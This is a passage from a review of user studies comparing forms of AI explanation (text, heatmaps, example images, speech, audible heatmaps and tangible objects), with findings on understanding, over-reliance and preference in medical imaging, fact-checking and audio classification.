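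Schemmer and colleagues found that people made better decisions with explainable AI than on their own, but found no further improvement over people who saw only the AI's prediction. The benefit may therefore have come from the prediction rather than the explanation, and the difference between text and tables may partly reflect how useful the predictions were.

In a larger meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) also found that adding explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. They did not compare forms of explanation, so their analysis does not show whether good charts improve performance while bad ones worsen it.

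### What changes the result

The experiments that compared forms directly look like this side by side:

| Experiment | Tests of understanding | Ratings and preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Szymanski and colleagues, 2021 | Lay users better with text | Lay users preferred graphics |
| Tambwekar and Gombolay | Tree better than text | Text rated more useful than the tree |
| Hein and colleagues | Text better | Text more satisfying |
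| Nyberg and colleagues | No reliable difference | Similar usability |
| Rago and colleagues | No clear difference | Text often rated above SHAP charts |
| Delarue and colleagues | No real test | Diagram ranked first most often |
| Ain and colleagues | Not tested | Graphics ahead on trust and satisfaction |
| Vancompernolle Vromman and colleagues | Not tested | No difference between chart and text |

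In the first row, people preferred graphics but understood text better. In the second, they rated text as more useful but understood the diagram better. These results suggest that preference is a poor guide to understanding, whichever form people prefer.

The results probably vary partly because participants were asked different kinds of questions, as the theory of cognitive fit predicts. For example, a tree is well suited to following a rule to its outcome, and a sentence to stating how an app works. In the Bayesian network experiment, graphics were furthest behind text for judging the size of an effect and slightly ahead for tracing routes. These differences are in the direction the theory predicts but are too small to confirm it.

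Expertise also matters, though not always in the same way. In the driving experiment, experience with computer science increased the advantage of the tree and the program over text, both in people's predictions and in some of their ratings. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, yet the tree still produced the best predictions overall, so people without that experience could probably use it too.

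Delarue and colleagues, by contrast, found a statistically clear advantage for text over the network diagram among people who considered themselves experts on recommender systems, but not among the others. This is weak evidence, since there were only 11 non-experts and the measure was a questionnaire. It does show that "expert" is too broad a label. Someone who can read program code may have no special skill with network diagrams, and a doctor may know a lot about a disease without ever having seen a SHAP chart.

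Ain and colleagues found that familiarity with charts made no significant difference to how people rated graphics and text. Their graphics were simple, though, and familiarity may matter more for unusual charts or for tests of understanding. In the driving experiment, people's beliefs about whether they learned better from pictures or words also had no significant influence, so asking users whether they are "visual learners" is unlikely to be a good way to choose an explanation for them.

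Evidence that personality changes the effect of graphics is limited. Ain and colleagues found that graphics increased trust and satisfaction for people of average or high conscientiousness, but not for less conscientious people. Graphics also gave agreeable people a greater sense of control, and increased trust except among people who rely heavily on intuition. These were the four significant effects among 40 combinations of ten characteristics and four ratings, and about two would be expected by chance. The researchers report that a correction for multiple tests supported their results, but 54 people is a small sample for detecting such subtle effects.

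Results were mixed for another trait, need for cognition, which is the tendency to seek out and enjoy mental effort. Szymanski and colleagues found in 2023 that people with a greater need for cognition tended to trust text or graphics alone more than the hybrid. Ain and colleagues found that the trait had no significant effect on the choice between graphics and text. The two studies compared different things, so both could be right, but neither gives designers much reason to adapt explanations to personality.

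The quality of the particular chart may matter as much as any of this. In the book experiment, the network diagram and the SHAP chart were both graphics, but participants ranked them very differently and found the SHAP chart less usable. Delarue and colleagues had also revised the network diagram after 12 people discussed the first version, which showed other readers as well as books, in interviews. The interviewees wanted to know the books' genres and authors, and some found the thick and thin lines confusing. Text might have done better in the comparison if the experiment had used the original diagram.

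Text can be well or badly designed too. For the student recommender, Ain and colleagues translated every detail of the graphical version into words, including the similarity of each keyword to as many as five concepts. This made the content of the two versions equal, but someone writing an explanation from scratch would be unlikely to include such a list. Keeping the content identical may therefore burden one form with material that suits the other. Researchers can instead give each form the content that suits it, but then they can't tell whether people are responding to the form or the content. A designer choosing between a good chart and a good paragraph needs this second kind of experiment, because it compares each form at its best.

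Most of these explanations were also short. The well-being feedback covered five factors, and the car's policy had three levels of tests. Even if charts and text work equally well with five factors, charts could still save time with thirty, as Larkin and Simon's account predicts. Few of the experiments report how long people took with each form. A chart that people understand as well as text, but in half the time, would help a loan officer with a hundred applications to check.

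## Experiments comparing heatmaps and text for images

Heatmaps are the usual explanation for image classifiers, but they help people make better decisions only on some tasks and make little difference on others. Two large experiments compared heatmaps with text, one using chest X-rays and the other photographs of skin. In both, text made people more likely to follow wrong advice from the AI, which researchers call over-reliance, although in the skin study this was clear only for lay people.

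### Heatmaps compared with no explanation

One of the clearest successes for heatmaps was in an electronics factory. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024), workers made 9,600 judgements about whether products had defects. The median error rate was five times lower when workers saw a heatmap with the AI's prediction than when they saw the prediction alone. Heatmaps also improved performance in an experiment with medical images.

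Heatmaps work well for inspection because a defect is in a particular place, and workers who know where to look can often see whether something is wrong.

Results from other tasks are less encouraging. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps for images, 47 of which compared the maps with no explanation. Of these, 26 found that the maps helped, 14 found that they hurt and 33 found no effect. The numbers add up to more than 47 because a study could find a benefit in one condition and none in another. Only about half of the 68 studies reported statistical tests of people's performance.

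Heatmaps often helped people notice that a model had learned a bad shortcut, such as recognising an object by its background. They rarely helped people classify the images themselves, whether these were pictures of everyday objects or similar bird species, medical scans, or sonar images of mines. However, people who learned to tell similar categories apart with the help of saliency maps did better in a later test.

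Müller counts a 2020 study by Alqaraawi and colleagues among the successes because the maps helped people identify the features the AI relied on and predict when it would be right. But Müller's review records whether a study found a benefit, not how large it was, so the maps may have helped only a little.

In tasks about the image, the maps helped only when the AI was right. This limits their value as a safeguard, since doctors most need help when the AI is wrong. The review cites an experiment by Sayres and colleagues in which saliency maps led medical experts to see disease in some normal images.

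A newer review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), is more positive. It found 34 studies that measured how explanations affected clinicians' decisions, and 23 of them reported a positive effect. These studies covered several kinds of explanation, so the result is not specific to heatmaps. Only six studies in the review measured safety, of which two reported positive results and two reported negative ones.

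Many studies of medical AI don't examine explanations. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* reviewed 20 studies of AI for scans that clinicians take and read where they treat the patient. Fifteen did not mention explanations, two showed them to users, and none tested whether explanations changed anyone's decisions.

### Chest X-rays with heatmaps, text or both

Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, compared heatmaps and text directly. Their 85 participants were doctors and medical students trained to read chest X-rays, but mostly not specialist radiologists. For each X-ray, an AI system suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and participants judged it not present, maybe present or definitely present. The AI was right 70 percent of the time.

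Each participant read 80 X-rays, 20 with each of four kinds of support: the AI's suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with text, or with both. The order was random. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same classifier made all the suggestions, so better suggestions can't explain the differences between conditions.

The heatmaps came from Grad-CAM, and the text came from a model the researchers trained on explanations in real radiology reports. The model learned to imitate how radiologists describe the location, size and severity of a finding, including how certain they sound.

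Three radiologists rated the factual correctness of each explanation from 1 to 7, separately from whether the suggestion was right. For example, an explanation might accurately describe a cloudy patch in the lung even if the AI's diagnosis was wrong. Kayser and colleagues divided the explanations at the median rating and named the four combinations:

| AI's suggestion | More correct explanation | Less correct explanation |
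|---|---|---|
| Right | Convincing | Confusing |
| Wrong | Misleading | Revealing |

A revealing explanation can help because the doctor can see from its mistakes that the suggestion may also be wrong, whereas a misleading one makes a wrong suggestion look better than it is.

Across all cases, accuracy did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support. But when the AI was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with text than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both together. With the more correct text explanations, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with a wrong AI suggestion than with no explanation.

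This harm does not show in the overall tie because text had an advantage when the AI was right. Because 70 percent of the AI's suggestions were right, a gain of about three points on those cancels a loss of seven points on the others.

Participants agreed with 67.3 percent of the AI's suggestions when they had text explanations, compared with an average of 63.8 percent in the other three conditions. Neither figure looks excessive for an AI that is right 70 percent of the time, so a hospital that monitored only how often its doctors agreed with the AI could miss the over-reliance.

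Adding a heatmap to the text improved accuracy most when the quality of the explanation matched the quality of the advice, as in the "convincing" and "revealing" cases:

| Support | Approximate accuracy in matching cases |
|---|---|
| Suggestion alone | 77% |
| Heatmap | 79% |
| Text | 77% |
| Heatmap and text | 84% |

These figures come from a statistical model that accounts for differences in participants' skill and in the difficulty of the X-rays. The benefit of the combination in matching cases remained significant after a correction for multiple tests, but some of the study's other differences did not.

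Doctors don't know in advance whether an explanation matches the advice. In the "confusing" and "misleading" cases, heatmaps reduced accuracy by 4.9 points compared with no explanation. Heatmaps combined with text reduced it by 3.9 points, although this was not quite significant (p = 0.06). A hospital would therefore benefit from adding heatmaps to text only if most of the explanations were the helpful kinds.

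Participants' preferences poorly predicted these effects. On average, they ranked text first, the combination second, no explanation third and heatmaps last. They also thought the model with heatmaps was 17 percent less accurate than the one with text, though both gave advice of the same quality. Doctors took 36.0 seconds per X-ray with the suggestion alone, 39.6 with heatmaps, 42.8 with text and 43.1 with the combination, so adding heatmaps to text took almost no extra time.

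### Skin photographs for lay people and doctors

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found a similar pattern among lay people. The team included researchers at Columbia, MIT and Stanford. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department (DBMI), gives the same main figures for lay people.

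The 623 lay participants each looked at 12 photographs and decided whether each showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar photographs with the same diagnosis, or a written explanation from GPT-4V, an OpenAI model released in 2023.

The table gives the change in accuracy with the AI's help, in percentage points:

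| Explanation | AI right | AI wrong | All photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Text | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Text had the largest effect, both in raising and in lowering accuracy, while the heatmap made little difference compared with the prediction alone. The overall figures for the four groups did not differ significantly. But when the AI was wrong, text reduced accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035).

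The overall benefit depends on how often the AI is right:

overall change = p × gain when right − (1 − p) × loss when wrong

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI is right. For text in this experiment, the result is 10/12 × 13.4 − 2/12 × 21.1, or about 7.7 points. If people reacted the same way to a less accurate AI, text would stay ahead of heatmaps until the AI's accuracy fell to about 60 percent.

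Text may therefore give better average accuracy even though it causes more over-reliance. Whether the gain in accuracy justifies the over-reliance depends on the type of error. The formula gives a missed melanoma and a false alarm equal weight, but a missed melanoma can kill. Most of the improvement in the experiment came from people recognising harmless moles.

The study also included 153 primary care physicians, who had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph. Without the AI, their first choice was right 11.5 percent of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and text raised it by 17.7, but the difference was not significant.

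Wrong advice from the AI hardly changed these doctors' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that the doctors resisted its mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because doctors who start at 11.5 percent accuracy can't drop much further. A doctor can also follow bad advice without scoring lower, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis.

The researchers also gave the doctors' task to 320 medical students and found that more of the students than of the doctors were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. However, a student who rejects the AI's wrong diagnosis but proposes a different wrong one also counts as deferential, so less skilled people would look more deferential even if they followed the AI no more often. The lay task didn't have this problem because it had only two answers, so anyone who was wrong when the AI was wrong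 had given the same answer as the AI.

Text explanations clearly helped doctors in one way, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with text and 0.08 without the AI.

Participants either made their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's or saw the AI's first, and this order may also matter. Among doctors with written explanations, seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share classified as deferential by 19 percentage points, more than for any other form of explanation. This comparison is fairer than the one with students because the researchers randomly assigned doctors to each order. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the two orders.

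The earlier study *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) tested an AI system that explained its diagnoses with text and marked regions. Dermatologists were more confident, and trusted the system more, than when they used one without explanations. Xu and colleagues cite the study as consistent with their own finding of no significant difference in final accuracy, so confidence and accuracy should be measured separately.

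### Wrong explanations for photographs of birds

In *Imperfections of XAI*, Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025) also varied the correctness of explanations, but compared text with example photographs rather than with heatmaps. The study is therefore only indirect evidence about heatmaps, but it shows how people react when they can see that an explanation is wrong.

The 136 participants identified 12 birds, first alone and then with the AI's advice. To explain the advice, the system gave some participants a description of the bird's features and others three photographs it had selected as similar. Each person saw three birds for each of the four combinations of right or wrong advice and correct or incorrect explanation, so the AI was right only half the time. A quiz divided the participants into 83 experts and 53 non-experts.

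A correct set of photographs showed three birds of the species the AI had named, while an incorrect set contained at least two birds of other species. An incorrect text contained a factual error, such as describing a grey head on a species that doesn't have one.

The correctness of the photographs strongly affected experts' decisions. When experts had first identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave wrong advice, they kept their own answer in 57 percent of cases if the photographs were incorrect, but in only 29 percent if the photographs were correct. Three matching photographs made the wrong species look plausible, while a mixed set probably made experts suspicious. With text, the difference was small and in the opposite direction.

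The same sensitivity did harm when the AI was right, because incorrect photographs led people to reject good advice. Overall, non-experts identified 49 percent of the birds when the photographs were correct and 37 percent when they were incorrect. With text, the figures were 49 and 43 percent. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that example photographs can be more deceptive than text. One could also say that people responded more to the quality of the photographs than to the quality of the text, which helped or harmed them depending on the advice.

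The form of explanation had no significant effect on overall performance, but its effect depended on people's cognitive style. Those who said they preferred to think in words did better with text, and those with a less verbal style did better with photographs (p = 0.044).

This is weak support for matching explanations to personality. The researchers tested 18 hypotheses and counted results with p below 0.1 as significant, so chance alone could produce about two positive results. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. With correct text, the verbal group reportedly averaged 63.5 percent, which is impossible if its experts averaged 60.7 percent and its non-experts 50 percent.

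### Why text may persuade more than a heatmap

Xu and colleagues suggest that text is persuasive because it connects what people see to a conclusion. People shown a heatmap have to work out why a bright patch matters, but in a text explanation they can read that a mole has an irregular border and that irregular borders suggest melanoma. They may then look at the mole again and see its border as irregular for the first time.

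In one example, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. According to the written explanation, "the shape of one half does not match the other half". This was partly true, since the mole was somewhat uneven, but a lay person could not tell whether it was uneven enough to suggest cancer.

Expertise could provide some protection against over-reliance. In Zewe's MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (2026), Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against a diagnosis they already have in mind, while lay people use it to form their opinion. This fits the lay results, but the X-ray participants had medical training and still over-relied on text. They may have known too little about X-rays, or the physicians in the skin study may have followed wrong advice more often than their scores suggest.

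Fluency seems to partly make up for poor content. When the AI was right, low-quality text helped lay people more than low-quality heatmaps or similar photographs did, and doctors reading X-rays were 6.6 points more accurate with less correct text than with less correct heatmaps. The doctors' result suggests that they accepted the advice despite the flaws in the text.

A confident tone probably doesn't fully explain over-reliance on the text. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions to GPT-4V may have encouraged such a tone. But the X-ray text also led to over-reliance, even though it imitated radiologists, who often express doubt.

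One advantage of heatmaps is that people can compare them with the picture. If the model suggests pneumonia but the bright patch lies outside the lungs, a doctor has a good reason to doubt the suggestion. Kayser and colleagues found some evidence of this in their X-ray study. When participants correctly rejected the AI's advice, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. The researchers did not find this for text or for heatmaps and text combined.

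But this check works only if the error is visible in the heatmap. Müller describes experiments in which heatmaps for right and wrong predictions looked almost identical, and people failed to spot the mistakes. If the model bases a wrong diagnosis on the right part of the lung, the heatmap may even reassure the doctor. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* cites a study in which even radiologists had difficulty interpreting heatmaps for prostate abnormalities.

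Together, these mechanisms could explain why the combination succeeded in the X-ray study. The doctor learns from the text what to look for and sees on the heatmap where the model found its evidence. If the text describes fluid at the base of the left lung but the heatmap highlights the right shoulder, the doctor can easily notice the mismatch. However, the experiment did not test whether participants made such comparisons.

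### Form, content and correctness

None of the three experiments that compared forms put the same content into each one:

| Study | Advice | Correctness of the explanations | Difference in content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kayser and colleagues | Same classifier and accuracy for every form | Radiologists rated it, and the researchers chose cases with a wide range of ratings | Text can give location, size, severity and certainty, while heatmaps show mainly location |
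| Xu and colleagues | Same classifiers and accuracy for every form | Dermatologists rated it, but the researchers did not set it | Text adds medical criteria that heatmaps lack |
| Spitzer and colleagues | Same accuracy for both forms, but mostly different birds | The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect explanations | Text names features, while photographs show whole birds |

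The X-ray study separates the quality of the advice from the form of the explanation particularly well, but it doesn't fully separate form from correctness, because a rating of 5 for a heatmap may not mean the same as a 5 for a text. Kayser and colleagues point out that text is more specific, so it has more chances to be right or wrong. They therefore treat the ratings for each form separately in their statistical model.

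The errors in the bird study also differed in how easy they were to notice. Three birds of different species are obviously inconsistent, but noticing a wrong detail in a description requires knowing the species. People might have reacted just as strongly to text if its errors had been equally obvious, such as a description that contradicted itself.

The source of the text matters too. In the skin study, a separate classifier made the diagnosis and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it. GPT-4V's task was to explain each diagnosis, right or wrong, rather than check it. The results therefore show how people respond to a fluent argument for a given conclusion, and may not apply to text that reports only what the classifier used.

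A cleaner experiment would vary form and content separately. One group could see an outline around the upper left edge of a mole, and another could read "the model relied mainly on the upper left edge". Two more groups could receive the same outline or sentence with an added reason, such as "because the border is irregular". If over-reliance rose only when the reason was present, the added content would be responsible. If it also rose with the sentence alone, people would be responding to the written form.

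## Speech, sound and touch

Few researchers have built explanations that people hear or touch. One sizeable experiment presented the same content as text, speech and charts, and speech did well. However, the AI in that experiment never made a mistake, so the result may only show that people follow spoken advice more readily.

### Judging online claims with a spoken explanation

In *Understanding the Role of Explanation Modality in AI-assisted Decision-making*, Robbemond, Inel and Gadiraju (2022) asked 375 people to judge the credibility of claims from the internet. The study used 40 claims that the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact had already assessed, ten in each of four categories: not credible, somewhat not credible, somewhat credible and credible. Each participant rated one claim from each category on a slider from 1 to 100. A rating was correct if it fell in the quarter of the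 scale that matched the claim's category.

Five of the six groups had help from an AI system, and the sixth had none. The system's written explanation gave a verdict, the probability that the claim was true, the number of web articles for and against it, and the average credibility of the sources. The audio group heard a synthetic voice read the same text. The graphics group saw a bar chart of the probability, a pie chart of the articles and a bar chart of the sources' credibility. Another group received the graphics with the text, and another received the graphics with the audio.

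| Explanation | Participants | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Audio | 58 | 55.6% |
| Graphics and audio | 57 | 55.3% |
| Graphics and text | 61 | 49.6% |
| Text | 62 | 47.2% |
| Graphics | 57 | 38.6% |
| No AI help | 80 | 34.1% |

People who saw only graphics did not do significantly better than people with no help (p = 0.32), and adding graphics to audio made almost no difference. The groups' answers to questionnaires about trust and usability did not differ significantly.

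Audio's lead over text is less certain than it looks. Robbemond and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two, and a standard test on their percentages gives a p-value of about 0.08. This overstates the evidence, because the test treats each person's four ratings as if they came from four different people. Graphics with audio also scored higher than graphics with text, as the modality effect predicts, but by a smaller margin.

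The comparison with graphics may not be entirely fair either. The text and audio both opened with a verdict in words, such as "somewhat credible", which matched one of the four categories, while the charts seem to have shown only numbers. A one-line verdict above the charts might have improved the graphics group's score.

A more serious problem is that the AI's advice was always correct. Its probability always fell in the right quarter of the scale, so anyone who copied the number onto the slider would have scored 100 percent. The experiment therefore can't show whether participants judged the claims well or just followed the AI. Participants also agreed with the system more as they went on, and the share of correct ratings rose from 35.5 percent on the first claim to 63.2 percent on the fourth. If some of the advice had been wrong, the audio group might have made the most mistakes, much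 as text did the most harm in the experiments with X-rays and skin photographs. Robbemond and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test wrong advice. They also did not give any group the verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone could account for the improvement over no help.

Most of the improvement came from the explanations persuading participants to believe true claims. Participants were generally sceptical, and the average rating in every group was below 50 even though half the claims were at least somewhat credible. On claims that were not credible, only the group with graphics and text did significantly better than the group without help.

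In a 2021 experiment, Ana Valeria González and colleagues tested explanations from a system that answers factual questions, sometimes wrongly. Participants received the explanations on a screen or by voice, and had to accept or reject each answer. Explanations based on the evidence the system had retrieved could help in either medium, but the best kind differed between the two. Designers therefore can't assume that an explanation they tested on a screen will work equally well when a voice assistant reads it out.

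### Listening at someone else's pace

The written explanation in the experiment with online claims has about 55 words. Someone reading 250 words a minute would finish it in 13 seconds, while a voice speaking 150 words a minute would take 22. The nine-second difference hardly matters for one claim. But a voice would need 48 seconds to list all the contributions in a loan model with thirty inputs, at about four words each. Few listeners would remember the third contribution by the time they heard the thirtieth.

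In *Effects of Feature-Based Explanation and Its Output Modality on User Satisfaction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) studied how an explanation's content interacts with its delivery. Their system recommended restaurants and gave its reasons as text or speech. They varied the number of reasons, whether the explanation mentioned drawbacks (such as good food but high prices), and whether it referred to the user's situation, for instance by saying the atmosphere suited a family dinner.

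Of the three factors tested, the number of reasons and the reference to people's situation affected satisfaction with the system among those who read the explanations. None of the three made a significant difference for those who heard them. The researchers had predicted weaker effects for speech because listeners can't slow down or go back over a long sentence. The result fits that prediction, but satisfaction ratings don't measure which details listeners missed, and listeners may have taken in every reason without caring about it.

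Zhang, Chen and colleagues also cite a study of podcast recommendations by Yang and colleagues, in which people who heard the list explored fewer podcasts than people who saw it and focused more on those near the top. If listeners treat reasons the same way, a spoken explanation of a loan decision should start with the debt ratio and probably stop after two or three inputs.

Rajhans and Khawarey reach a more specific conclusion, that text is more efficient while speech produces better-calibrated trust. But their comparison is a simulation with 360 generated samples, and its results depend on what they assumed about listeners. They define efficiency as the share of information a person retains divided by mental load:

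efficiency = information retained / (α × duration + β × complexity)

Here α and β are constants that set how much duration and complexity add to the load. Duration is in the denominator, so a slower medium scores worse unless something else makes up for it. Part of text's advantage therefore comes from the formula itself.

Their measure of trust is the average gap between how much people trust the system (T) and how often it is right (Q):

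trust error = average of |T − Q|

If speech raises trust, it can improve calibration only for systems that people trust too little to begin with. Suppose speech raises trust from 0.60 to 0.75. If the system is right 80 percent of the time, the gap between trust and accuracy shrinks from 0.20 to 0.05. If the system is right only half the time, the gap grows from 0.10 to 0.25. Rajhans and Khawarey expected voice to cause some over-trust.

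### When the eyes are busy

The case for speech is stronger when people have to look at something else. Robbemond and colleagues cite an overview of in-car information systems, which found that people drove better, reacted faster and had a lower mental load when they received information through more than one sense. They also cite an experiment in which participants played crisis managers passing on the locations of earthquake victims, where a combination of text and speech worked best. Both results concern information in general, and an explanation is usually longer and less urgent than a direction or a warning.

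The length of a spoken explanation matters a good deal in a car. A sentence such as "I braked for the cyclist ahead" takes more than two seconds to say, and a car at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 33 metres in that time. If the car is still moving, the driver may hear the reason only after passing the cyclist. A short tone from the cyclist's direction would be faster, but it would convey only the location of the problem. A fuller explanation could wait until the car stops, when the driver could just as well read it.

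Speech also helps because it is hard to overlook, as the experiment with the fast-paced game showed. But an explanation that is hard to overlook may irritate a driver who already understands why the car slowed down.

Augmented reality adds computer graphics to the view of the real world through glasses or a phone. The glasses can outline the cyclist, so the wearer doesn't have to look away to a dashboard or search for something described in words. But graphics, especially a heatmap spread over half the street, can cover what the person needs to see. Speech leaves the view clear, but it is a clumsy way to describe locations, as written text is. Combining an outline with a spoken word or two would probably avoid both problems, as long as the outline appears when the words are spoken.

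### Turning sound into a picture

To explain models of audio data, researchers mostly turn the sound into a picture and put a heatmap on it rather than use sound.

The picture is a spectrogram, with time running from left to right and frequency from bottom to top. Bright areas mark strong frequencies. A computer makes it by cutting the recording into short, overlapping stretches and measuring the frequencies in each:

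S(m, k) = | Σₙ x(n) × w(n − mH) × e^(−2πikn/N) |

Here x(n) is sample n of the recording. The function w keeps one short stretch and fades out the rest, and H is the distance from one stretch to the next. N is the number of samples in the calculation. The sum measures how strongly frequency k is present in stretch m, and S(m, k) sets the brightness of one cell of the picture.

Once the sound has been converted into a picture, such as a spectrogram, an image classifier can process it and Grad-CAM or a similar technique can explain the result. Buck, Cosma and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness in Explainable AI*, say this approach is popular because many audio models already use spectrograms and because the explanation tools for images are mature and easy to add. They consider the pictures suitable for the engineers who monitor industrial machines. Zhang and Lim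 (2022), in *Towards Relatable Explainable AI with the Perceptual Process*, think spectrograms are too technical for lay people, and even for many specialists who aren't engineers.

Heatmaps over spectrograms are hard to interpret partly because a patch of a spectrogram rarely corresponds to one sound. In a photograph, the pixels of a dog's ear are next to each other, and the ear usually hides whatever is behind it. A spoken vowel has energy at several separate frequencies at once, and a slamming door can add energy at the same frequencies. A bright patch in the heatmap may therefore cover parts of two sounds and miss most of both.

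Becker, Ackermann and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting and Explaining Deep Neural Networks for Classification of Audio Signals*, show the uses and limits of such heatmaps. They made 30,000 recordings of 60 people saying the digits zero to nine, and trained networks to recognise either the digit or the speaker's gender. To explain the networks, they used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network. Each unit divides its share of the score, called its relevance, among the units that fed into it, in proportion to their contributions. For example, if a unit has a relevance of 6 and its two inputs contributed 2 and 1, the inputs receive 4 and 2. At the end, every cell of the spectrogram has a relevance score.

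For gender, the heatmap's highest scores were at low frequencies, which suggested that the network relied on the basic pitch of the voice. The researchers tested this by stretching or compressing the frequencies so that men's voices had roughly the pitch of women's and vice versa. Accuracy fell from about 96 percent to 20 percent, meaning that the network gave the opposite gender about 80 percent of the time, which confirmed the idea. For the digits, however, the researchers struggled to connect the highlighted areas with anything a person would recognise, such as the individual sounds of a word.

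The team also trained networks on the raw sound wave, without a spectrogram. Silencing the 1 percent of samples with the highest relevance reduced accuracy on digits from 92.5 to 77 percent. Silencing the same number at random left it at 92 percent, and silencing the loudest reduced it to 85 percent. The relevance scores identified samples that mattered to the network, but a listener can learn very little from a list of 80 important instants in one second of sound.

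Other heatmaps of sound may misrepresent the model. Buck and colleagues tested four techniques on a system that listens for faults in 14 types of machine. They removed one band of frequencies at a time, retrained the model and compared the change in its output with the importance each technique had given to that band. Occlusion, which hides small patches of the spectrogram and measures the effect, came closest to the model's real behaviour. Techniques based on gradients, such as Grad-CAM, often failed to identify the bands the model depended on, which could lead an engineer to look for a fault in the wrong part of a machine. The test may favour occlusion a little, since both work by removing parts of the sound.

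Most explanations of audio models still mark regions of the input, as Das and Hitzler (2026) observe in *Bridging Neural Representations and Symbolic Semantics in Audio Classification*. Das and Hitzler try to describe parts of the model in words instead. Their program measures 57 properties of a three-second clip and converts extreme values into tags such as "soft", "bright" or "rhythmic". It then looks for a combination of tags that goes with high activity in one unit of the network, for example "soft and melodic". The researchers checked the descriptions against the network's activity on new recordings. This tests whether a description fits the unit, but not whether users understand a tag such as "bright" in the way the program applies it.

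### Explanations of sound that people can hear

An explanation can also be in the same medium as the data. For sound, one way is to replay the recording with the unimportant parts turned down, so the listener hears roughly what the model relied on. Becker and colleagues added these "audible heatmaps" in a later version of their paper and reported a user study in which the audible heatmaps were easier to interpret than visual ones. This is encouraging, but the task was recognising single spoken digits. With a recording of a busy street, turning down most of the sound might leave a series of clicks that nobody could identify.

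Zhang and Lim ran a larger test with a model that recognises emotions in speech. Their recordings came from actors who spoke the same neutral sentences in eight ways, such as happy, fearful or calm. The researchers prepared three explanations:

- a bar below the recording, coloured to show which moments mattered most (saliency)
- recordings of the same actor saying the same words with a different emotion (counterfactuals)
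- a written comparison of the two recordings on six cues, such as loudness, shrillness and speaking rate, each marked lower, similar or higher

The researchers had wanted to generate the counterfactuals by computer. A classifier recognised the intended emotion in only 31 percent of the generated voices, so they used recordings by the actors instead. They also chose only cases in which the model was right and the explanations made sense. The results therefore show how well these explanations could work with better technology.

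In a first study, 14 people thought aloud while using the system. Many found the voices intuitive, and several already imagined how a neutral voice would sound before they decided. Participants had more trouble with the coloured bar. One took it for a graph of the speaker's changing tone, and another wanted the colour on the words themselves.

The researchers then recruited 175 people online and gave each person one of five versions. Participants heard a voice and had to name the emotion. They saw the explanation but not the model's answer.

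| Explanation | Compared with no explanation |
|---|---|
| Saliency | No reliable improvement |
| Counterfactual voices | Possible improvement (p = 0.016) |
| Counterfactual voices and cues | Clear improvement (p = 0.0007) |
| All three | No reliable improvement |

Because the team ran many comparisons, it counted only p-values below 0.005 as significant. By that standard, only the combination of voices and written cues helped. Adding the saliency bar to that combination removed the clear benefit, which is a reason not to add every available explanation to an interface. Participants with all three explanations took 26 seconds per recording, compared with 21 seconds for those with none, so they may have spent some of their attention on the least useful explanation.

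The saliency bar and the voices differ in technique as well as medium, so this result doesn't establish that sound works better than graphics. The bar marks where the evidence is, while the voices show what a different emotion would have sounded like, which a visual version of saliency can't do. Playing only the important moments aloud would have made a better comparison with the bar.

The voices also may not have explained the model. Participants heard labelled examples of how the same actor sounded when angry or sad, and one participant described choosing the emotion whose recording matched best. Anyone could do this without learning anything about the model, and the examples would probably help even without an AI system.

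### Lego bricks, a puck and a pinball machine

Research on touch is at a much earlier stage. Colley, Väänänen and Häkkilä (2022), in *Tangible Explainable AI*, combined a list of explanation types with a list of ways in which people interact with physical objects. They illustrated the result with a model that predicts whether someone has diabetes from factors such as age and body mass index:

| Explanation | Proposed object |
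|---|---|
| Feature importance | A physical bar chart, or sliders that are stiffer for more important inputs |
| Counterfactual | Objects on an interactive table that users move until the prediction changes |
| Decision tree | A game with electronic playing cards |
| Partial dependence plot | A sandbox with colours projected onto the sand according to its height |

Colley and colleagues built none of these for the paper, and some would need testing to find out how people interpret them. For instance, a stiff slider is meant to show that an input matters to the model, but a user could just as reasonably conclude that the input is hard to change in real life, which is true of age but less so of weight.

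The team later made two simple mock-ups, which Väänänen, Colley and Häkkilä summarise in a 2024 workshop paper. In one, Lego bricks showed the two factors that mattered most for a recommended recipe, preparation time and cost. In the other, users moved a puck over a surface to see how two factors affected the choice of a jogging route. Ten people tried the mock-ups in pairs, while a researcher following fixed rules stood in for the AI.

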